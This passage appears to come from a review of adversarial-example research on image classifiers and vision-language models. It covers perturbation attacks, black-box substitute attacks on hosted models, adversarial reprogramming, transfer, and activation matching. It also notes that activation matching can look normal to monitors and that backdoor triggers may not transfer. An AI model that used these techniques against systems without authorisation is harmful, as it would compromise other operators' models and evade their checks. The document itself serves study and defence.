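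Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, had more success with smaller perturbations. They adjusted the pixels of one photograph until the model's internal encoding of it resembled that of a second photograph, position by position, rather than trying to make the model produce a particular sentence. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the second photograph's main object, confirmed that it was present, and denied that the original object was present.

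| Largest change per pixel value | Complete replacement, Qwen3-VL | Complete replacement, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 66.1% |
| 16/255 | 72% | not tested |

These figures come from 469 pairs of photographs. A single language model scored all the answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not check its scoring against human judgement, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off. On short videos, a change of at most 1/255 produced complete replacement in 35.9% of cases. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted success rates above 45% on another model, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, at the larger perturbation sizes.

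Zhang and colleagues also ran two other attacks on Qwen3-VL under the same caps. On photographs, the attack that aimed directly at the output text levelled off at around 24%. The other, which they adapted from an earlier untargeted method, produced no complete replacements on photographs at any perturbation size, though it reached 2.3% on video at 16/255. This supports the conclusion from the MNIST noise control, because perturbations under the same cap had very different effects depending on how the attacker chose their direction.

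Unlike the code for most older classifiers, the standard code that prepares an image for Qwen2.5-VL blocks gradients, so attackers write a replacement that lets gradients through. If they also tested the altered image with the replacement, an apparent success might depend on that code, and a checksum of the weights would not catch the error. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* avoids this problem by using the replacement only to compute the perturbation and the original code for the test.

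### Attackers who can only send inputs

Another way to rule out tampering is to deny the attacker access to the weights. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks for customers and ran them on its own computers. The researchers could send an image and read the label that came back, but they could not see or edit the network's design or parameters.

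To attack MetaMind's network, Papernot and colleagues sent it a small set of digits and used the returned labels to train a network of their own, called a substitute. They then altered each digit in the direction that most changed the substitute's output, sent the results to MetaMind for labels, and trained the substitute again. After six rounds, they computed perturbations on the substitute with the fast gradient sign method and sent the altered digits to MetaMind. The attack relies on these perturbations transferring from the substitute to MetaMind's network.

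MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits, although its accuracy on clean digits was 94.97%. It misclassified 78.72% when the attackers started from 100 digits they had drawn themselves on a laptop trackpad. The substitute in that version labelled only 67% of clean test digits correctly, so the attack worked even with a fairly poor imitation of the network. Similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google produced error rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. All of these attacks were untargeted.

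Papernot and colleagues uploaded the training data to MetaMind themselves, but they used the ordinary MNIST training set without poisoning it, and their attack did not depend on their control of the data. They could query the network only after training had finished, and they describe a deployed network as having a fixed set of parameters.

When a company runs the network on its own computers, the evidence against tampering is an outsider's lack of access to the weights, not a measurement of them. She can't compute a checksum of the network, so she has to trust that the company doesn't swap in a new version between queries or train on the images she sends. She can resend her clean images to see whether their labels have changed, but if the service returns only labels, she will miss small changes in the scores.

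Query-only attacks can also be so weak that they need to be compared with random noise. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* tested one on a multimodal model called LVR, using the model's answer probabilities and a simple search that kept any change that helped the attack. Accuracy fell from 70.66% to 57.33% after 50 queries and to 49.33% after 300, but the attack was only marginally better than random perturbation. Most of the damage might therefore have come from the model's general sensitivity to noise, so the drop in accuracy is poor evidence that the search had found an especially harmful direction.

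### A new task for an unchanged network

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) describes an attack that made six networks trained to label ImageNet photographs count squares instead. The attack left the networks unchanged, although their behaviour changed so much that it could seem to have altered the classifier.

"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" used an ImageNet classifier to count squares without changing its weights. Each input was a large image with a small picture at its centre, 36 pixels wide and containing one to ten squares. The area around the picture held a coloured pattern, called an adversarial program, which was the same for every input. The first ten ImageNet labels stood for the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. Gradient descent adjusted the pattern until the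 network gave the right label for each count.

The six networks counted correctly between 97.6% and 99.99% of the time. With other patterns, they identified handwritten digits that weren't used to make the patterns with 95.0% to 97.5% accuracy. They also classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with 59% to 69% accuracy.

Elsayed and colleagues contrast their method with transfer learning, the usual way to give a network a new task, which changes some of the network's parameters. Their method also trains parameters, but these are the pixel values of a pattern in the input, about 264,000 of them for the counting task. The attacker also supplies code that translates the network's labels into counts, such as "ostrich" into "ten". The complete system of pattern, network and translation code computes something new, but the network itself is still the same function from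 large images to ImageNet labels.

The previous section showed that adding a constant perturbation to every input has the same effect as changing the first layer's biases. Elsayed and colleagues note that their program, a constant pattern added to every input, likewise amounts to a first-layer bias, though a convolutional network would need a separate bias for each position. Someone could therefore produce the same counting behaviour by editing the network instead of adding the pattern, but the edited network would also handle ordinary photographs differently. The original networks should label ordinary photographs as before once the pattern is removed, and anyone can check this because the weights came from a public library.

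A linear classifier can't be reprogrammed this way. Suppose the attacker controls the last two inputs of the four-input classifier, and the first two, *a* and *b*, carry her data. The score is 0.5*a* − 0.5*b* plus a constant set by the last two inputs. She can push all the answers towards "positive" or "negative", but she can't change how the classifier weighs *a* against *b*. In a deep network, the pattern can switch nonlinear units on or off and so change how later layers process the picture in the middle. Reprogramming therefore depends on the network's nonlinearity, whereas ordinary adversarial examples work even on linear classifiers.

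Much of what makes this reprogramming possible seems to come from training. Elsayed and colleagues repeated the digit task on the same six network designs with random weights. Five reached only 10% to 45% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. The sixth, a 50-layer ResNet, reached 93%, so training is not always necessary. They could not tell whether the other five lacked the capacity for the task or were just harder to optimise. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) examines how training affects reprogramming and mentions later work that made ImageNet networks classify DNA sequences.

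When Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the digits so that they no longer looked like images of anything, the trained networks still classified them with about 97% accuracy. Resemblance between the old and new tasks therefore does not explain the result either.

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) combines reprogramming with query-only access. An attacker can't add a faint pattern to words because they are discrete, so the attack learns a rule that rewrites each input from the new task as a sequence the text classifier accepts. In the black-box version, the attacker can find a working rule without seeing the classifier's weights. The attack submits rewritten sequences to the classifier and adjusts the rule using a reward for labels that are correct for the new task.

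## Experiments that carry perturbations to other networks

Tests on a single network depend on a check, or at least a promise, that its weights stayed the same. Transfer experiments depend less on this because the attacker computes a perturbation on her own network, the source, and then shows the altered image to a separate network, the target. Even if a bug in her code retrained the source, the target would be unchanged. So if the target misclassifies the altered image, the error must come from the image and from what the target learned in its own training.

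The argument assumes that the target classified the original image correctly. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) therefore counts only the images that the target classified correctly before the perturbation. The argument also assumes that the two networks don't share an earlier fault. If someone had poisoned a public data set, every network trained on it might respond to the same trigger, and the trigger would seem to transfer between them. The best experiments therefore use networks that have as little as possible in common.

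### Two halves of MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits of MNIST into two halves. On one half they trained two networks, A and B, with hidden layers of different sizes. On the other half they trained network C, which had the same design as A. These are the three networks from the noise comparison in the previous section. They also took the test digits they had altered to fool each network and fed them to the other two.

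| Change to the test digits | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations made for A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Perturbations made for B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Perturbations made for C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
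| Made for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Perturbations made for A caused ten times as many errors on B as noise did. They had a much weaker effect on C, which shared no training images with A, but C's error rate on the MNIST test digits was still 5.9%, more than double the 2.4% for noise.

The low figures are partly due to the search for the smallest perturbation that works, which leaves an altered digit only just on the wrong side of the source network's decision boundary. A network with a slightly different boundary can easily classify such a digit correctly. Enlarging A's perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, without changing their direction, raised the error to 98% on B and 43% on C. Noise of that size still caused less than 3% error.

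The four-input classifier shows why size matters. Its weights were (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) flipped its label for the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4). Suppose two other people train classifiers for the same task and get different weights.

| Weights | Original score | After the perturbation | After one half as large again |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.4, 0.3, −0.6) | 0.11 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
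| (0.7, 0.1, −0.1, −0.7) | 0.13 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

Without any change to the classifiers, the perturbation transfers to one but falls just short on the other, where it has to be larger to work. The weights of the first are at an angle of about 15° to the original weights, and those of the second at about 53°, so the same perturbation has less effect on the second.

### Transfer between larger networks

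Recent measurements on photographs show how much transfer depends on the attack method. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed untargeted perturbations of 1,000 images on a ResNet-50, changing each pixel value by up to 16/255, and tested them on other networks. These are some of their success rates on the ResNet-50 itself, on VGG-16 (another convolutional network) and on ViT (a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches).

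| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| The same method in ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum, using gradients from nearby images as well | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |
| GRA, another attack of this family | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

The ten-step attack fooled the source almost every time but transferred worse than the single-step attack, which fooled the source only half the time. A plausible reason is that repeated steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the source that other networks don't share. The success rate on ViT ranged from 7.5% to 46.3%, although ViT was the same network throughout. Wang and colleagues count every altered image that a target gets wrong, so the lowest rates may include some errors the target would have made without the alteration.

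Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested whether adversarial training affects transfer. Their attacker could not see the target's parameters or query it, a stricter condition than in the attack on MetaMind. They used four small network designs as sources and eight larger ones as targets, and trained each design both with and without adversarial training. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered photographs, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

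| Source | Standard target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained networks were the hardest targets to fool with perturbations from standard networks, but the easiest to fool with perturbations from other adversarially trained networks. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training gives different networks similar features, and therefore a shared weakness. They also correctly note that this training changes the learned representations, but the defender made that change before any of these attacks began.

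### Learning from the perturbations

Separately trained networks might share errors because they learned the same patterns from similar data. This is the explanation that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose. They define a feature as any function *g* that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero over the data. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

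$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\,g(x)\,\big] > 0 .$$

A useful feature is non-robust if permitted perturbations can reverse that agreement:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] < 0 .$$

A faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of frogs than of dogs could be a feature of this kind. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a network will use the texture if it helps, even if people can't see it. An attacker can then add the texture to a photograph of a dog.

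To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard classifier on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class *t*, computed a small perturbation that made the classifier label the image *t*, and saved the altered image with that label. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

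In one version, they picked *t* at random for each image. In the other, *t* depended on the original class, so every dog might become a "frog" and every cat a "deer". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's photographs into a few broad classes.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
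| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The version with fixed targets is more striking, even though its accuracy is lower. A network that had learned from the visible shapes in that training set would call ordinary dogs "frog" and get almost everything wrong. To recognise 43.7% of ordinary photographs, it must have learned from a pattern that the perturbation added to the dogs. The test frogs carry no perturbation, so the pattern must also occur in ordinary photographs of frogs.

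Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discussion and Author Responses* that if perturbations exploited only a quirk of the source network, the new network would instead learn to associate "frog" with a pattern that doesn't help it classify ordinary photographs, and it would do badly on the test.

On this account, the source network makes its errors because it had already learned to respond to these patterns during ordinary training. The new network's weights change during the experiment only because the experimenters train it on the perturbed images, using the usual gradient steps.

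Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, points out that images that are adversarial examples for a finished classifier could therefore also poison one still in training. If an attacker perturbs each training image towards the next class in the list but leaves the correct labels in place, the network should, by the symmetry of the labels, learn to associate the perturbation for "frog" with the label "dog". From the 43.7% result, Nakkiran infers that this network would label ordinary test images as the previous class in the list 43.7% of the time.

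#### Leaked shapes and borrowed labels

One objection is that the new network might have learned from faint traces of ordinary visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear model on the random-target images using only ten features that provably withstand small perturbations. The model reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 63.3% for the new network. (Goh gives the second figure as 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result.) These features therefore account for about a quarter of the new network's accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing. The share could be larger, since Goh describes his 23.5% as a weak lower bound.

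With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues explain the difference using a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that a perturbation can shift by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature's average agreement with them starts at zero, and the perturbation raises it to 0.1, which a network can learn from. If every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog "cat", the agreement starts at −1 and the perturbation raises it only to −0.9, so the visible feature still points to the wrong class. The fixed-target result is therefore the better evidence for non-robust features.

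Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the perturbations might not be needed. He trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, and used it to label the training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it had labelled wrongly, unperturbed and with those wrong labels. A new network trained on these got 49.7% of the ordinary test set right. In another experiment, he had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be an "8". A network trained on the clothing with those labels recognised 91.04% of real digits.

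Wallace concludes that the labels leak information about the network that produced them and that the new network partly recovers it, a process known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network could do well on the test only if the features it learned from the first network work on ordinary images, and that this is their own hypothesis.

The reply is only partly persuasive. Wallace's results show that a new network can do well after training on wrong labels even without perturbations, so good test accuracy alone doesn't prove that the perturbations supplied the patterns. Neither explanation requires the attack to have changed the source network.

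#### From shared features to transfer

If networks share errors because they share features, designs that learn more from one network's perturbations should also be fooled by them more often. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that did better on the ordinary test set were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the prediction, though five designs is a small sample.

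Adversarial examples may also transfer for reasons that have little to do with useful patterns. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, started two networks from different random weights and trained them to tell cats from dogs. Before training, their adversarial directions were almost perpendicular, as random directions in 3,072 dimensions should be. After one training step on 128 images, the angle between them was below 40°, although both networks' accuracy was still at chance. BenShmuel attributes the effect to the first weight updates, which are similar even when the networks train on different images.

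His measure counts two nearly opposite directions as closely aligned, because he converts every angle above 90° to its supplement. This is a weakness, since a perturbation that harms one network would then help the other. The experiment still gives a reason not to treat every shared direction as a learned class pattern.

### Examples that fool only one network

Nakkiran set out to make adversarial examples that would not transfer. He trained one network to attack and ten more of the same design from different random weights. At each step, his attack reduced the sum

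$$L(f,\,x+\delta,\,t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

The first term pushes the attacked network *f* towards the target label *t*. The second keeps the other ten networks, *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>10</sub>, on the correct label *y*. He then tested the resulting adversarial examples on newly trained networks not used in the attack, and counted a transfer only if those networks gave the target label. He also repeated the fixed-target relabelling experiment with these examples.

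| Perturbation | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | Ordinary test accuracy after training on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ<sub>∞</sub> limit | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ<sub>∞</sub> limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Standard, ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's examples learned from the visible shapes, as a person would. They gave ordinary images the label of the next class in the list, calling dogs "frog" for example, between 70.8% and 75.9% of the time. His perturbations evidently contained little that helped networks recognise real frogs. He calls such examples bugs, meaning errors that come from one trained classifier rather than from patterns in the data.

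Nakkiran also built a task in which bugs were the only explanation for adversarial examples. The images were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier that measures brightness can withstand very large perturbations on this task. He instead trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so overfitting had created the weakness.

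Engstrom and colleagues accept that bugs exist and say they never denied it. They argue that fixing bugs won't get rid of adversarial examples, since some come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between transfer and features, because the examples that didn't transfer were also the ones a new network couldn't learn from.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how often ordinary attacks find "adversarial bugs", altered images that fool one set of weights but barely affect others. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and procedure but different random starting weights. They compared the average output of these four on the original and altered images, and divided the difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. The score is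 near 0 for a bug and near 1 when the alteration changes the four networks' output about as much as a real change of class would.

| Largest change per pixel value | Successful examples scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

These figures are for a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. With very small perturbations, most of the successful attacks exploited bugs, and with larger ones, nearly all exploited features that the other networks shared. Nakkiran's examples show that bugs also exist at 8/255, but an attack has to be designed to find them.

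Bugs, the adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks, are also more fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to altered images. Standard examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, whereas 85.7% of examples deliberately made not to transfer went back to the original label. The relabelling results also held. With standard perturbations, random and fixed targets gave accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%, compared with 11.3% and 7.8% with non-transferring ones.

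Crawford and colleagues think that bugs and feature-based examples lie on a continuum, which makes any cut-off between them somewhat arbitrary. Their comparison networks also share a design and a training set, so a high score could reflect that design as well as a pattern in the data.

In this dispute, a "bug" is an error that training left in the network, not something that went wrong later. The two sides disagree about why training leaves errors that attackers can find, but both assume that the attack does not change the weights.

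### When a perturbation does not transfer

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fool the attacked network 98.6% of the time and newly trained networks 0.8% of the time, although nobody tampered with the attacked network. So if an altered image fools a suspect model but not several newly trained networks, that does not show that someone tampered with the suspect model.

Perturbations can fail to transfer for many ordinary reasons. A perturbation may be too small, as with many of Szegedy and colleagues' digits, or the attack may fit it too closely to the source network, as the ten-step attack on ResNet-50 seems to have done. The transfer rate also depends on which network is the source. Perturbations made for A fooled B on 26.2% of digits, while those made for B fooled A on only 6.25%.

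A backdoor would also fail to transfer, because a clean network has not learned to respond to the trigger. The investigator would therefore see much the same result whether the image exploited a bug or a backdoor, and a score like the one Crawford and colleagues use could be low in both cases. Training more networks for comparison would not show which it was, since each has its own weights and bugs. The investigator would still need a reference copy of the suspect network.

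## Measurements inside the network during an attack

Anyone with a network's weights can record its activations at every layer while it processes an altered image. Changes in the activations help explain how a perturbation too faint for people to notice can produce a wrong label while the weights stay the same, but they are not evidence that the network was tampered with.

### Matching another image's activations

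Most attacks aim at the label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed at the layers inside the network instead. They started from a source image *x*, picked an unrelated guide image *x*<sub>g</sub>, and searched for a slightly altered source *x*′ whose activations resembled the guide's:

$$\min_{x'}\; \|\phi_k(x')-\phi_k(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty < \varepsilon .$$

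Here φ<sub>*k*</sub> turns an image into its activations at layer *k*, and ε is the largest allowed change to any pixel value, usually 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The objective contains no label. φ<sub>*k*</sub> appears twice with the same weights, and the optimiser changes only *x*′. The weights must stay fixed because changing them would also change the target, φ<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*<sub>g</sub>).

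In the four-input classifier with weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), the score is the only activation. The altered input (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5) differs from the original, (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4), by only 0.1 at every coordinate. It scores −0.05, but so does the very different input (0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.8), so the two cannot be distinguished by their activations.

A layer with fewer units than the image has numbers must map many different images to nearly the same activations. Sabour and colleagues worked mainly with CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. CaffeNet takes in 154,587 numbers and has 4,096 units in its last hidden layer, FC7, so many possible images should share the guide's activations there. It is surprising, though, that one of them lies so close to almost any photograph.

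In a test on 100 random pairs of photographs, each source image was altered to match its guide's activations at FC7, with pixel changes capped at 10/255. CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's label, and gave it the guide's label in 95% of cases. Several other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. On average, the distance between the altered image's FC7 activations and the guide's fell to 12% of its original value. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images.

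Sabour and colleagues also counted active units, those with an output above zero. The table shows the number of units active for both the source image and the altered image, as a percentage of those active for at least one of them. The last column is for an ordinary attack on the label, in the style of Szegedy and colleagues.

| Layer of CaffeNet | After activation matching | After an attack on the label |
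|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional layer | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

In the convolutional layers, the share of active units barely changed, so activation matching had mostly switched some units off and a similar number on. Even the ordinary attack left only 39% of the active units in common at FC7. An attack can therefore replace nearly all of the active units without changing the network's weights.

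An attack can also produce activations that look normal. In two statistical tests, the activations of the matched images were typical of those that natural images produce near the guide. Activations from ordinary label attacks were less typical. Someone searching the recordings for abnormal patterns could therefore miss an activation-matching attack.

#### Networks that had learned nothing

To see whether the effect comes from training, Sabour and colleagues repeated the attack on CaffeNet with random weights. The figures below give the percentage of the original distance to the guide that remained after the attack, with the cap at 10/255.

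| Weights | Second convolutional layer | Normalisation layer after it | FC7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 66% | 66% | 12% |
| Random, made mutually perpendicular | 78% | 69% | 12% |
| Random | 81% | 73% | 26% |

Matching activations at FC7 worked as well with one kind of random weights as with trained ones. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the network's structure may be a significant factor, which fits with many images sharing the same activations. The number of units in a layer doesn't fully explain how well the attack works, though, because the normalisation layer has less than a quarter as many units as the convolutional layer before it, yet in the trained network the attack did equally well at both.

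How closely an altered image matches the guide still depends on the network's weights. In a CaffeNet fine-tuned (trained further) on photographs labelled by style, the search at FC7 often stopped before it got close to the guide. Sabour and colleagues think fine-tuning may have distorted the network's original representation of natural images. When altered images were tested on networks they weren't made for, those networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually didn't give the guide's label.

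The same idea works on current systems. Zhang and colleagues' attack on the Qwen vision-language models, described earlier, matched the models' internal encoding of one photograph to that of another.

### "Altering the internal layers"

This attack did not edit the network, though a widely read survey suggests that it did. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) credits Sabour and colleagues with generating adversarial examples by "altering the internal layers" of deep networks. A layer consists of units and the weights that connect them, so altering one would ordinarily mean editing the model.

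The attacker only has to read the network's weights and doesn't need permission to write to its memory. The attack alters the values the layers compute for one image.

The phrase is probably loose wording. In their definitions, Akhtar and Mian call an adversarial example "a modified version of a clean image", which correctly describes Sabour and colleagues' attack. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), gives the objective in a form where the optimiser varies only the altered image.

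The phrase "manipulation of deep representations" in the title of Sabour and colleagues' paper may have contributed to the confusion. Their abstract is more precise because it refers to the internal representations "of an image", which are activations.

### How a small change grows from layer to layer

In the table of active units, the altered image shares 78% of active units with the source in the first convolutional layer but only 12% by FC7. The difference between the two images grows as they pass through the network. Szegedy and colleagues had already proposed an explanation for this growth.

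A deep network applies its layers one after another. Write ψ<sub>*k*</sub> for what layer *k* does to its own input, and let *L*<sub>*k*</sub> be a limit on how far that layer can stretch the difference between any two inputs *a* and *b*:

$$\|\psi_k(a)-\psi_k(b)\| \le L_k\,\|a-b\| .$$

For a fully connected layer, *L*<sub>*k*</sub> is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU units and max pooling never increase the difference between the original and perturbed activations, so the calculation can omit them. A perturbation *r* can move the final output by at most *L*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>2</sub>⋯*L*<sub>*K*</sub>‖*r*‖, where *K* is the number of layers.

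Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper limits on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a difference between inputs. The limits were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Their geometric mean is only about 5.5, but their product across the eight layers is about 790,000.

The product of the layers' limits is only an upper limit on growth, and it may be far above any growth that occurs. Suppose one layer triples the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer triples the second and leaves the first unchanged. Each layer has a limit of 3, so the product is 9, but no change to the input grows by more than a factor of 3, because the two layers stretch different directions. To reach the full product, a perturbation would have to enter each layer pointing in the direction that layer stretches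 most.

The figure of 790,000 does not prove that AlexNet has adversarial examples, as Szegedy and colleagues emphasise. Only a small product would be conclusive, because it would guarantee that no small perturbation could change the output much. The limit depends on a perturbation's size and not its direction, so it is the same for an attack and for random noise of the same size. In the MNIST experiments, however, such noise did almost no harm. Finding out whether adversarial examples exist therefore takes an attack.

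Stretching is only part of how activation matching works. Sabour and colleagues replaced CaffeNet with a linear approximation, accurate only near the source image, and ran the attack on that. At FC7, this attack never reduced the altered image's distance to the guide below 80% of the original distance. On the real network, the distance at the same layer fell to 32% with a cap of 5/255 and 5% with a cap of 25/255. Unlike the approximation, the real network can switch units on and off as the image changes. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are too linear may therefore account for attacks on the label but not for activation matching.

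### Features that share dimensions

The growth limits don't show which perturbations will work. One proposed answer is based on how a layer stores information. In this line of research, a feature is a direction in activation space that stands for some property of the input, such as fur or the colour red. A layer with *n* units can have only *n* directions at right angles to one another. Networks appear to store more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

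The arrangement works because most features are absent from most images. Suppose that each feature *i* has a direction *v*<sub>*i*</sub> of length 1 and is present with strength *a*<sub>*i*</sub>, and that the layer's activations *h* are the sum of these contributions. When a later layer reads feature *j*, it gets

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum at the end is interference from other features. Networks can learn to ignore small amounts of it by setting a threshold below which a feature counts as absent.

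Suppose that 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and that the network detects the target when its reading exceeds 0.2. In an ordinary photograph, one of the 50 might be fully present, with strength 1, which adds 0.1 to the target's reading and leaves it below the threshold. If an attacker alters the image so that all 50 are present at a strength of only 0.05, each adds 0.005, for a total of 0.25. The network then detects the target feature, though nothing in the picture corresponds to it.

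When the signs are random, as in noise, the contributions typically add up to about 0.035, positive or negative. To pass the threshold, at least 46 of the 50 signs would have to be positive, which happens by chance about once in 4.5 billion tries. The overlaps and the threshold both come from training, and the attacker supplies only an unusual combination of strengths.

#### Tests where the features are known

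Nobody has a full list of the features in a real network, so researchers have tested the idea mainly on small artificial networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) gave a network several groups of numbers, one group per class, and trained it to identify the group with the largest total. They could recompute the correct answer after any perturbation, so they could be certain whether the network had made an error.

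Their network had two linear steps. A matrix *W*<sub>e</sub> compressed the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes, and a second matrix, with one row *w*<sub>*c*</sub> for each class *c*, turned the result into scores. To push an input from class *s* towards class *t*, the attacker has to raise the difference between the two scores. A perturbation δ raises it by (*w*<sub>*t*</sub> − *w*<sub>*s*</sub>)·*W*<sub>e</sub>δ, so the best perturbation of a given length satisfies

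$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

The right-hand side contains only trained weights. Anyone could calculate the direction before the attack began.

Perturbations found by projected gradient descent pointed in almost this direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random perturbations, it was zero. In a linear network, the gradient is already close to this formula, so the agreement isn't very surprising, and it doesn't show that the overlaps cause the weakness.

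Stevinson and colleagues varied the overlap between the directions a network learned for different classes to test whether overlap makes the network vulnerable. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempted attacks at each size they tried produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct one. When they added classes without adding dimensions, the network became steadily easier to fool. When they forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between other classes did not change that class's inputs. These experiments are good evidence that overlap causes the vulnerability in this artificial task.

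The arrangement of the features also affected transfer. Two networks that differ only by a rotation of their internal space have the same overlaps between features, and therefore the same best perturbations. Correlations in the training data forced separately trained networks into nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. Only 5% transferred when the inputs were uncorrelated, because each network learned its own arrangement.

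Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, ran a related test on a network trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 versions, varying how often each feature appeared in the data from 10% to 100% of examples. A network stores more features when each one appears less often. The more features a version stored per hidden unit, the more an attack distorted its reconstructions, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack.

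Gorton and Lewis changed the data, and superposition and vulnerability both changed as a result. The correlation of 0.99 between them doesn't prove that one causes the other. Each version was also tested on different data. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this and argue that it should have hidden the effect, since a network with fewer features active gives an attack fewer routes through the ReLU units.

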